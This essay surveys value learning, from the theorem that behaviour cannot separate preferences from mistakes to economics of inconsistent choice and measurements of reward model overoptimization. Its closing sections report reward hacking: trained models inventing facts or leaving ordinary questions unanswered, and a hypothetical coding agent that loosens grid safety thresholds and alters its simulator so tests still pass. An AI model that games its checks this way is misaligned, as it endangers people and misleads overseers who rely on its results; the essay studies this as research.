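This variation does not by itself make the reasonable explanations improbable as a group. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake, and reasonable people could answer each of them either way. Any particular set of answers takes 100 bits to specify. If nothing else had to be specified, a simplicity prior would give each set 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a degenerate pair. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, so together they would have as much weight as the degenerate pair, and the observer would be undecided between a degenerate explanation and a huge number of reasonable ones. The reasonable explanations are improbable as a group because they must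 also specify the questions themselves, including what a mistake is and where to look for one.

The complexity of the rules is hard to estimate. People recognise many mistakes easily, which makes the rules seem simple. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which most people find easy but nobody can write down as a short program. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long thought about rationality without finding a simple procedure that separates people's preferences from their mistakes. They accept that this isn't a proof.

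### Could the sensible explanation be the shortest?

The critic's main objection was that these arguments all rest on the wrong comparison. People's values and biases may be extremely complicated, but so is their behaviour. If the brain produces behaviour by planning how to get what the person wants, the shortest program for that behaviour might work the same way. That program would then contain the sensible planner and reward function. A degenerate pair would also need this program to generate the policy, so it would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

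A defender of the conjecture replied with an analogy to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a photograph, and another unpacks into the same photograph and a second, complicated picture. The second file must be larger unless the pictures are closely related. The photograph stands for the policy. The second picture stands for the full account of the person's mistakes, which only a sensible pair provides, not a degenerate one.

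But if the second picture is the negative of the photograph, a few extra bits are enough to produce it. Likewise, if a short program could calculate a person's mistakes from her policy, the sensible pair would be barely longer than the policy itself. The defender accepted that such a program was possible, but argued that the failure to find one was evidence that none exists. The critic thought this argument assumed what it needed to prove.

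The critic also argued that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. One could instead propose that the universe began empty and the laws list everything that happens, or that the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. A program could generate the history in the usual way and then rewrite it in either form, so these explanations would be only slightly longer than the simplest one. Yet most people think that physicists can use Occam's razor to find the real laws.

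Defenders replied that physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, and repackaging the laws doesn't change their predictions. The critic answered that scientists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, for example if somebody had published nuclear launch codes. If the laws simply list what did happen, they imply that nothing would have changed. Scientists can test many such claims by experiment, changing the conditions and seeing what follows. But the woman's policy already includes what she would do under every condition, and both the sensible and the degenerate pairs agree with all of it.

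It is also unclear why simplicity should be a guide to the truth here. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) identifies no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and expresses doubt that simplicity helps people make better decisions. The paper also quotes a 2025 argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who uses statistical learning theory to justify Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is simple. Even if this kind of argument succeeds, it supports simplicity as a way of learning to predict well, so it gives no reason to prefer one planner-reward pair to another when both predict every action correctly.

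Simplicity does sometimes seem to help us judge people's motives. The critic imagined someone who claims to care about the poor, but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective charities. We could suppose that he cares about the poor and add a separate excuse for each fact. It is simpler to suppose that he wants his friends to think he cares, and many people would draw that conclusion. But they are choosing between two explanations in which he wants something recognisable and pursues it fairly sensibly. They don't consider that he might want nothing, or that he might be trying to look as selfish as possible and failing.

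The conjecture still seems likely to be true, mainly because there is little reason to expect the shortest program for human behaviour to have a part that corresponds to what people want. It might describe how brain cells develop and affect one another, without containing a reward function. The critic suspected this too, and expected that a better theory would divide the mind into many components. People would then have to debate which components an AI system should serve and which it should improve on, and the length of the program wouldn't settle that debate.

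### Changing the measure of simplicity

One could escape the theorem by choosing a different programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some language the program for the sensible pair is just "0", while every other pair takes a very long program. Such a language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Someone would also have to know the sensible pair already to design such a language.

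In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice of description language matters less as data accumulate. An object's complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the choice of language can change the odds between two hypotheses by a very large factor, but enough observations will outweigh it if the hypotheses make different predictions. The planner-reward pairs that fit a policy all make the same predictions, so no amount of data will outweigh the observer's choice of language.

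Another suggestion is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The critic thought this might suit finite minds better, since a very short program could take an extremely long time to run. For example, it might simulate an entire universe in which somebody happens to write down the person's policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind, one that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length and one that adds the running time itself. Neither removes the pair in which she wants nothing, because its planner just runs her policy and takes no longer than the policy does.

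The pair in which she wants to do whatever she does is slower to run. The greedy planner checks the reward for every available action, and each check runs her whole policy to see whether it would choose that action. With 1,000 possible actions, the policy runs 1,000 times. This adds only about 10 bits if we count the logarithm of the time, but it could be a huge penalty if we count the time itself. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's code. If the code has the form "run the policy and give 1 for a match", the planner runs the policy once and takes the action it chooses. The same trick works for the pair with all the signs reversed. They only sketch the proof, which requires a planner that can take code as input, but the first pair causes the problem without this trick.

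Limiting the length of the reward function alone doesn't help, because a reward function that is zero everywhere is as short as possible. Limiting the length of the planner alone doesn't help either, because the greedy planner is also very short. Requiring the two to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not hybrids, which are easy to make. In the lunch example, the planner could choose salad when the queue is short, whatever the rewards, and the option with the highest reward when the queue is long. The reward function could then give 1 for crisps in a long queue and 0 for everything else, which would put half of her policy in the planner and half in the reward function.

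Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a hybrid may not be the simplest pair that meets this requirement, but see no reason to think a reasonable pair would be simpler. It is also hard to see why a description of what someone wants should be as long as a description of how she goes wrong. One could keep adding rules to exclude each new kind of hybrid, but the rules would increasingly describe the answer their author already had in mind.

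### Requiring the person to be good at getting what she wants

A more promising suggestion is to look for a simple goal that the person pursues effectively. One proposal in an online discussion makes this precise by comparing the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it. It measures complexity, C, by adding charges for computing time and memory to the length of a program. A policy π then has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some set of beliefs about the world, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

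C(π′) ≥ C(U) + (complexity of the beliefs) + g.

"Does at least as well" means that π′ has at least as high an expected utility under U and those beliefs. The proposal measures the complexity of the beliefs by their Kullback-Leibler divergence from a standard prior that favours simple worlds.

In chess, for example, the rules and the aim of winning fit on a page, but a program that plays like a grandmaster must either be long or need a lot of computation. A grandmaster's policy therefore has a high g if U is winning at chess.

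The degenerate goals fail this test. If U rewards a person for doing whatever she does, its code already contains her policy, so her policy is hardly more complex than U and g is close to zero. If U is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including the simple policy "always take crisps", so g can't be high either.

The proposal includes a conjecture that if a policy has a high enough g for one goal, any other goal that explains the policy equally well recommends nearly the same behaviour. Its author presented this against the view that nobody can deduce preferences from behaviour. A commenter objected that two different utility functions could still lead to the same best policy. The author replied that the aim was to find behaviour that serves the person's goal, even if the goal itself remains uncertain. The author later thought that the formal version of the conjecture was false,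 but that a modified version might work.

Even a modified version wouldn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the definition covers only goals that the person's behaviour serves well. It excludes planners that ignore what she wants or do the opposite. That seems reasonable for a grandmaster playing chess, but the woman's two-state lunch policy is so simple that no goal would get a high g.

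When behaviour is more complex, an AI system that searches for simple goals may mistake a means for an end. Suppose someone works hard to earn money for her children's education. "Have a lot of money" is a simpler goal than a full description of what she hopes her children will get out of their education, and she pursues it effectively. A system that adopted this goal on her behalf might refuse to pay the school fees.

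Other recent work also restricts the planner before inferring the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) derives its model of behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy, which also leads to noisy rationality. It discusses earlier methods for estimating the probability that an observed system is an agent with a goal and not "just a device". Abdel Sadek and colleagues also need such restrictions to prove their guarantees for people who are still learning what they like.

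One could give the AI system a prior over what people want that isn't based on simplicity. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that the system would need a joint prior over reward functions and policies, which amounts to the assumptions that Occam's razor fails to provide.

### Looking beyond behaviour

A participant in the discussion of Occam's razor suggested that the observer should use what people say about themselves, but such statements are evidence of what people want only if the observer assumes that they are sincere and understand themselves. For example, if a man watching television says he would be exercising if he were more rational, his remark seems to describe both his planner and his reward function. But a complete policy already includes everything he would ever say, so a reward function that gives him 1 for doing whatever he does also explains the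 remark.

The observer could also study how brains work and how they evolved. Some apparent biases may be efficient ways of using limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved, and this could provide a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and, like Christiano, they deny that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

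Even complete knowledge of a very simple program may not reveal a goal, although looking at the process that produces someone's choices can help if the observer knows how to interpret its parts. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent called H that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). It starts by pressing B(0) over and over. If someone else presses a third button, X, H switches to B(1), and if they press X again, it switches back. After a large number of turns it shuts off. Even with the whole program known, there are three natural candidates for what H wants. It may want to press B(0), in which case pressing X makes it malfunction. It may want to press B(1), in which case it malfunctions until somebody presses X. Or it may want to press whichever button X has selected, in which case it never malfunctions. Someone who wanted to help H should leave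 X alone in the first case and press it once in the second, while in the third it makes no difference.

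## Adding assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

If neither behaviour nor simplicity can separate a person's values from her mistakes, an observer has to assume something more. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, that no observation of behaviour could establish. Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy markets in which competing suppliers sell the same product at different prices and consumers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would object to calling this a mistake, since people would rather pay less for the same thing. The observer can find these mistakes by comparing bills, but has no similar way to settle whether crisps are better for someone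 than salad.

Assumptions that are both true and precise enough to use are hard to find. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong considers the assumption that a person knows exactly what she wants and is noisily rational, which is precise but false. The alternative assumption that she has a noisy impression of what she wants is also false. The assumption that she has an imperfect idea of what she wants and is biased is certainly true, but it is too imprecise for an observer to know what to infer when she chooses a packet of crisps.

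### What people assume about one another

People infer each other's preferences all the time, so one approach is to find out what they assume and give an AI system the same assumptions. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards, each showing a person's choice between bags of sweets. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, X. Someone who takes X when she could have had A, B, C or D probably likes X, but someone who takes a bag containing X, A, B and C over a bag containing only D may just want more sweets. About half the students instead saw the same choices with electric shocks in place of sweets, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

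Jern and colleagues compared these judgements with a model that assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, with a 40 per cent chance that it is worth 2. If she chooses X over A and B, the chance that X is worth 2 rises to 56 per cent. If she chooses a bag containing A and X over a bag containing B, it rises only to 45 per cent. If X is in both bags, it stays at 40 per cent.

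The model's ordering had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ordering for sweets, and at least 0.90 for shocks. Individual students' orderings had an average correlation with the group's of 0.90 for sweets and 0.76 for shocks. The lower figure may reflect different ideas of what tolerating a shock means. Someone who accepts both A and X to avoid B can probably stand X quite well, while someone who picks X over A or B may find all three very painful, but X slightly less so. Jern and colleagues found signs that different groups of students used different criteria.

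People may not always reason backwards from choices in this way. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences*, asked 480 people to predict choices between bundles, such as holidays with different numbers of days on the beach and on a cruise. Participants treated goods that only work together, like bicycle frames and wheels, differently from goods that can replace each other. But simple rules, such as taking the bundle with the most of the preferred good, matched their answers about as well as a model based on utility functions. An AI system that learned people's shortcuts might judge familiar choices as they do but misjudge unfamiliar ones.

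Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, yet people judge one another's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. This seems right, though people may learn a great deal from one another. An adult can tell a child that something was a mistake, but to learn from this the child must already assume something about what adults mean and whether to believe them.

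Agreement does not show that the shared assumptions are correct. The people choosing sweets and shocks were imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check the students' answers against. People can also agree because they all overlook the same mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, and that people are partly blind to their own. Observers who had never heard of anchoring would see someone pay a high price for chocolate after thinking of a high number, and conclude that she loves chocolate.

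An observer using this approach could ask many people which of the woman's lunches were mistakes, and fit an error model and a reward function to their answers. The result would converge as the answers accumulated, but only to the opinion of that group of judges. If 80 per cent of them thought she was giving in to temptation, asking more people would only make that percentage more precise. Judges from another culture might explain the same lunches differently, just as Americans and Indians explained behaviour differently in the 1984 study.

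### Trusting some behaviour more than the rest

When the woman says she would rather eat salad, we could trust her remark more than her choice of lunch. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed a careful version of this. The AI system would first learn only how people want their lives to go while they are working out what they value. They might want a safe place to think, other people to talk to and some help from the system, but no strong pressure from it or anyone else. The system would then infer the full utility function only from lives that fit this description.

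Shah replied that this was still an error model, because it assumes that anything people do could be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought it better than most error models and possibly good enough, but it could be wrong. For example, people might say they want to be free from manipulation when they would be better off letting the system argue with them over what they care about.

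The reader agreed, and admitted they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their life to go. They wanted to be free from manipulation only because they didn't know how to let an AI system change their mind safely. Shah accepted that the method would therefore not find the true utility function, but thought it might come close enough for the future to be great.

A small calculation shows how much work the assumption does. In an earlier example, an observer's odds stayed at 9 to 1 in favour of crisps, however many lunches went by. Now suppose the observer assumes that people report their preferences correctly 80 per cent of the time. Her remark about salad reduces the odds to

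9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25 to 1.

A second remark makes the odds 16 to 9 in favour of salad, and a third makes them about 7 to 1. The odds now converge because of a single added number. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something similar, with a few minimal assumptions and enough data to infer the rest.

However, the calculation treats every remark as independent evidence. If she says "salad" because it sounds healthier, she will say it every day, and the tenth remark adds nothing to the first. The 80 per cent is also an assumption that we cannot test by observing her lunches. Someone who thought that people are right about their own preferences only 20 per cent of the time would become certain from the same remarks that she likes crisps.

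What people say after careful thought may also depend on what they happened to think about. Another reader in the discussion expected that they would have different values if they had discovered certain writers in a different order. Shah thought that a person who hears one convincing moral argument might form different goals from someone who hears another. The reader hoped that the order would rarely matter for the things they considered most important, as long as nobody was pressuring them. One could test this with unlimited simulations by presenting the same arguments to the same person in many different orders. If the answers didn't cluster, somebody would have to choose which order to use.

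Another option is to trust long patterns of behaviour over single choices. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) develops this idea for people who choose according to their plans. Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* illustrates it with a man called Emmett. On this view, what matters is whether his choices over time express a commitment, not whether he got the best snack on a particular day. The proposal is meant for people who admit to a self-control problem. If the woman has resolved to eat salad on working days, we could count the 70 times she chose crisps as lapses. If she has never made such a resolution, the proposal doesn't help. The observer will probably have to trust what she says to find out whether she has.

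### Looking inside the chooser

Two people can make the same move for opposite reasons, and the difference may be visible in how they reached it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, also called Alice, who holds two kings that make a full house with the cards on the table. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been betting as if his hand is very strong. Alice can fold, or she can call, in which case the better hand wins the money.

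She calls. If she wants the money, she has presumably judged her chances by the cards, which make her almost certain to win. But perhaps she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In that case she has presumably judged her chances by his confident manner, and is calling because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

Her algorithm could settle the question if its variables mean what their names suggest. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if the chance is below one half. The first Alice appears to want money, and the second appears to want Bob. But if the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program is really Bob's chance, that program calls when Bob will probably lose, and the second Alice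 wants money too.

The parts of a human brain don't come labelled with what they represent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or how to connect an internal symbol with what it stands for. Experiments could help with part of it. If a signal in Alice's brain rises whenever she gets good cards and falls whenever she gets bad ones, it plausibly represents her chance of winning. It is harder to tell which part of her brain represents what she wants. Even knowing an agent's complete program can leave this open, as the button-pressing agent H showed.

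One could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand. If she calls with the better hand and folds with the worse one, most people would conclude that she plays for money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works in practice, but point out that we make huge normative assumptions when we analyse other people's behaviour. We would have to assume, for instance, that Alice wants the same thing whether or not she knows Bob's hand, and that she isn't trying to lose and failing.

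### Keeping only the comparisons that never change

Economists face similar problems when they try to work out whether a policy makes people better off. In an experiment published in 1990, Kahneman and two colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Infante and colleagues note that the gap seems irrational, but that we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

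The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a cautious criterion for such cases. They distinguish the objects a person chooses between from the *ancillary conditions*, which may affect her choice but which the observer considers irrelevant to her welfare. One object counts as better than another only if she prefers it under all conditions. Suppose one person would give both median answers. The mug is then better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but the criterion leaves the mug and $5 unranked. A best fit would rank them, but the ranking would depend on the mix of questions. An observer who minimised the number of contradicted choices would rank the mug above $5 if more than half the questions were about selling, and below $5 if more than half were about choosing.

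Leaving options unranked can discard real preferences, even though it seems more honest. The woman in the ice cream shop sometimes took each flavour over each of the others, so an observer who drops every contradicted comparison would rank none of them. More data can make this worse. Someone who truly prefers vanilla to mint but slips once in a hundred choices has a 37 per cent chance of never slipping in 100 choices, and less than a 1 per cent chance in 500. As the choices accumulate, the best fit converges to her true ranking, while the observer who drops contradicted comparisons ends up with no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by starting from what a person is willing to choose in each situation, which an observer with a record of noisy choices doesn't know.

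They also suggest ignoring choices made under conditions that impaired the person's attention, her handling of information or her ability to do what she intended. This can make the ranking more complete, but only if the observer can tell which choices to ignore. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon rather than after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, or possibly the workers who had just eaten couldn't imagine being hungry, in which case the observer should ignore the after-lunch choices instead.

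A doctor with an unconscious patient has to rank the treatment options. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker suggested a way to do this using a survey in which the patient had made hypothetical choices between treatments. The doctor fits the patient's answers to prospect theory, a model that allows for misjudging probabilities and giving losses more weight than gains. The doctor then replaces these distortions with the neutral values that expected utility theory requires, and uses the corrected utilities to choose a treatment.

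A simple version of this correction assumes that the sellers made the mistake, and it values the mug at $3.12. If losses count 7.12/3.12 ≈ 2.28 times as much as gains, a mug worth $3.12 explains both answers, and removing the extra weight on losses leaves that value. Someone who thinks that people appreciate things properly only once they own them would correct the buyers instead.

### Is there a consistent person underneath?

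Most of these corrections assume that a person has consistent preferences that her mistakes conceal. If so, more data may reveal them. For example, in a model of shopping by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people give too much weight to whichever feature of a product stands out. With enough observations, an economist can work out the weights they would use if nothing stood out. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this approach *preference purification*. They object that it treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell, and that it uses psychology only to explain how the shell interferes. Nobody, they say, explains how the agent came to have consistent preferences.

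Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns a cafeteria that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler made famous. Customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, and the director wants to arrange the food so that they do better by their own judgement. For Sunstein and Thaler, this means giving customers what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all the powers on that list but is otherwise just like Joe.

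SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, he could apply it perfectly, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that one exists. If it doesn't, reasoning can't settle the choice, and SuperReasoner still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front. He could follow that inclination without breaking any principle of good reasoning. Removing all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

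If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, "arbitrarily if necessary". Infante and colleagues see little sense in saying that Joe had this preference all along. Similarly, according to a post on an LSE blog, desires for health or tastiness are vague and there may be several permissible ways of trading them off, so inconsistent choices need not involve any mistake.

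Thoma (2020) considers this a powerful critique, but other philosophers have defended purification. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of the process that produced them. On this account, purification does not require an agent inside Joe who reasons perfectly. Fumagalli (2025) also answers the objection about inner agents in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

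Appealing to structural rationality may remove the psychologically implausible part of purification, but it doesn't make the answer unique. Joe's preferences would be equally consistent whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit.

### Constructing a value function

A consistent value function could still be worth adopting even if the person didn't already have one. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, revised his own preferences to make them consistent. When he first saw Allais's lotteries, his choices violated expected utility theory, including his own axioms. He then rewrote the lotteries as prizes for a hundred numbered tickets. In each of the two choices, the options differed only if one of the first 11 tickets came up, so he concluded that the other 89 were irrelevant and that he should choose the same way both times.

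Savage could have become consistent by taking the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times, and the theory didn't determine which choice he should change. He thought people must decide such cases by reflection, and that deduction would usually help little. So two people could begin with the same choices, accept the same theory, reflect carefully and end up with different utility functions.

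Armstrong has long stressed that working out human preferences partly means constructing them. His research agenda starts from *partial preferences*, limited comparisons a person makes in her mind, such as thinking that salad would be better for her health, without considering anything else. He aims to combine these into one utility function, using her preferences about her preferences to help resolve conflicts.

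Suppose the partial preferences of the woman choosing lunch give crisps 4 points for taste and salad 3 points for health, so crisps win. If she also wishes that taste mattered half as much to her, salad wins by 3 to 2. But she may also wish that she worried half as much about her health, and then crisps win again, by 2 to 1.5. Somebody has to decide which of these wishes count, how much, and what to do if they conflict. If the rule for deciding this is fixed and her answers don't change, the result will converge as the observer learns more of her partial preferences, though under a different rule it may converge to a different lunch.

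If there is no hidden value function to match, we need another way to judge the result. We could ask the person whether she accepts it once she understands how we reached it, and check whether it changes when we vary the procedure slightly, such as by asking the questions in another order. Passing these tests would give her less reason to object to the result, though it wouldn't make the result true.

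Different observers may still start from different assumptions. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find that economists have reached no consensus on which assumptions to make, and urge them to state their values openly. One such value is *consumer sovereignty*, the view that whatever a person chooses in a given context is best for her in that context. Another is that what is best for her should not depend on irrelevant features of the context. Economists could hold both as long as they assumed that such features never affected choices. When the features do affect choices, the two values conflict. Consumer sovereignty implies that the mug is worth $7.12 to a seller and $3.12 to someone choosing, while the other value requires a single figure.

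Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider a weaker principle, *normative individualism*, which is arguably the most desirable one to keep. Under this principle, one option can be better for a person than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and must be better if she would choose it in all of them. Observers who accept this will agree that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to someone who would give both answers. But they can still disagree about the woman's lunch without breaking the principle, because she has chosen both crisps and salad. An observer who trusts her remark to her colleague will order salad, and one who trusts the tally will order crisps.

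## Giving the inferred value function to an AI system to maximise

An observer who slightly overestimates how much someone likes a dish will make slightly wrong predictions about what she has for lunch, but an AI system that maximises the same estimate can make a much larger mistake. The system searches its possible actions for the one with the highest score, and actions that the estimate overrates are more likely to score highest. They may also be actions that nobody in the data ever chose.

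### Why maximising magnifies errors

Suppose a system picks one of 100 dishes that a woman has never tried. The dishes' true values and the errors in the system's estimates are independent, and each has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the dish with the highest estimate looks about 3.5 better than a typical dish but is really about 1.8 better, so half of its apparent advantage is error.

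The woman still gets a much better dish than she would at random. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for errors of this kind. The fraction of the apparent gain that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. This fraction doesn't depend on how many dishes the system searches, so a longer search still helps her, though always by less than the system estimates.

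*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks every option correctly, so this error does no damage. The dangerous errors are large ones about unusual options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three outputs, which we can adapt to a chatbot that gives a good answer 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 49 per cent of the time and a bad one 2 per cent of the time. Users would accept these answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score is 0.6 times this probability, plus 0.4 if the answer has a confident tone, which only the bad answer has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest.

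The score ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would pass most tests. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(strength × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Strength of optimisation | Average learned score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but later it replaces good answers with the bad one. The learned score rises throughout.

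### Measurements

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in the reward models that AI developers train on comparisons. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the human. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on most of these. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

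The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For the best of n answers, the gold score followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised language model and the original, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results. But independent, bell-shaped errors could not have made the gold score fall, so the proxies must have had errors of a more harmful kind.

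*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Leaving out the explicit value function therefore doesn't remove the problem.

More recent experiments show that the decline is not inevitable, though much of the apparent improvement may still be illusory. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models against two proxies and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off and did not fall much. They attribute this to a penalty for moving away from the original model. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell further.

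Their two proxies predicted the gold model's preferences equally well, with 79.8 per cent accuracy. One gave higher scores to confident details. Models trained against it invented facts in 97 to 100 per cent of answers about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, compared with 83 to 95 per cent before this training. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained against it left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Two value functions can therefore fit the same choices equally well but lead to very different behaviour when a system optimises them.

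More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with independent rewards, the average gain from M comparisons is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the permitted divergence from the original model and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow roughly in line with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

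In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the best achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to √log M, as Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well. The theory assumes that labels are either exact or noisily rational, so it describes how slowly gains grow even when the mistakes average out.

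### Very capable maximisers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the danger grows with a system's competence. Its example is a superintelligent coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that took random actions could hardly change the code.

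Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that an objective must contain if a very capable system is to maximise it safely. The minimum is

(1/a) × D(v ‖ q).

Here a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this chance is highest. v is the lowest safe performance, and q is slightly above the performance a system would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q. If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

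That is only about 300 kilobytes, and a is already small in this example. The requirement becomes too large to meet if safe outcomes are much rarer. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first were unattainable. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a reward, but still treats the groups as independent. Human values are more regular than this, since someone who objects to a blackout in one town will probably object to a blackout in the next. A safe objective may therefore need much less information than the theorem implies.

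They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, there is some objective and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than acting without any information. The theorem doesn't specify that amount. In the chatbot example, likewise, moderate optimisation improved the answers and strong optimisation made them worse.

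### Acting when the posterior stays divided

So far the system has had a single estimate, but at the lunch counter no amount of watching rules out either of two hypotheses. The woman may like crisps and choose salad by mistake 30 per cent of the time, or she may like salad and give in to crisps 70 per cent of the time. Suppose that if she likes crisps, they are worth 1 to her and salad is worth 0. If she likes salad, it is worth 5 and crisps are worth 0, because she regrets every packet all afternoon. One observer starts with a probability of 0.9 that she likes crisps, and another starts with 0.8.

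| The system's policy | Value if she likes crisps | Value if she likes salad | Expected value at 0.9 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always order crisps | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Always order salad | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Let her choose | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A system that maximises the most probable value function orders crisps for both observers, without accounting for the consequences if that function is wrong. A system that maximises expected value over both hypotheses orders crisps only if the probability that she likes them is above 5/6, so it orders crisps for the first observer and salad for the second. Seeing more of her lunches won't make the observers agree, so their expected-value systems will keep ordering different food.

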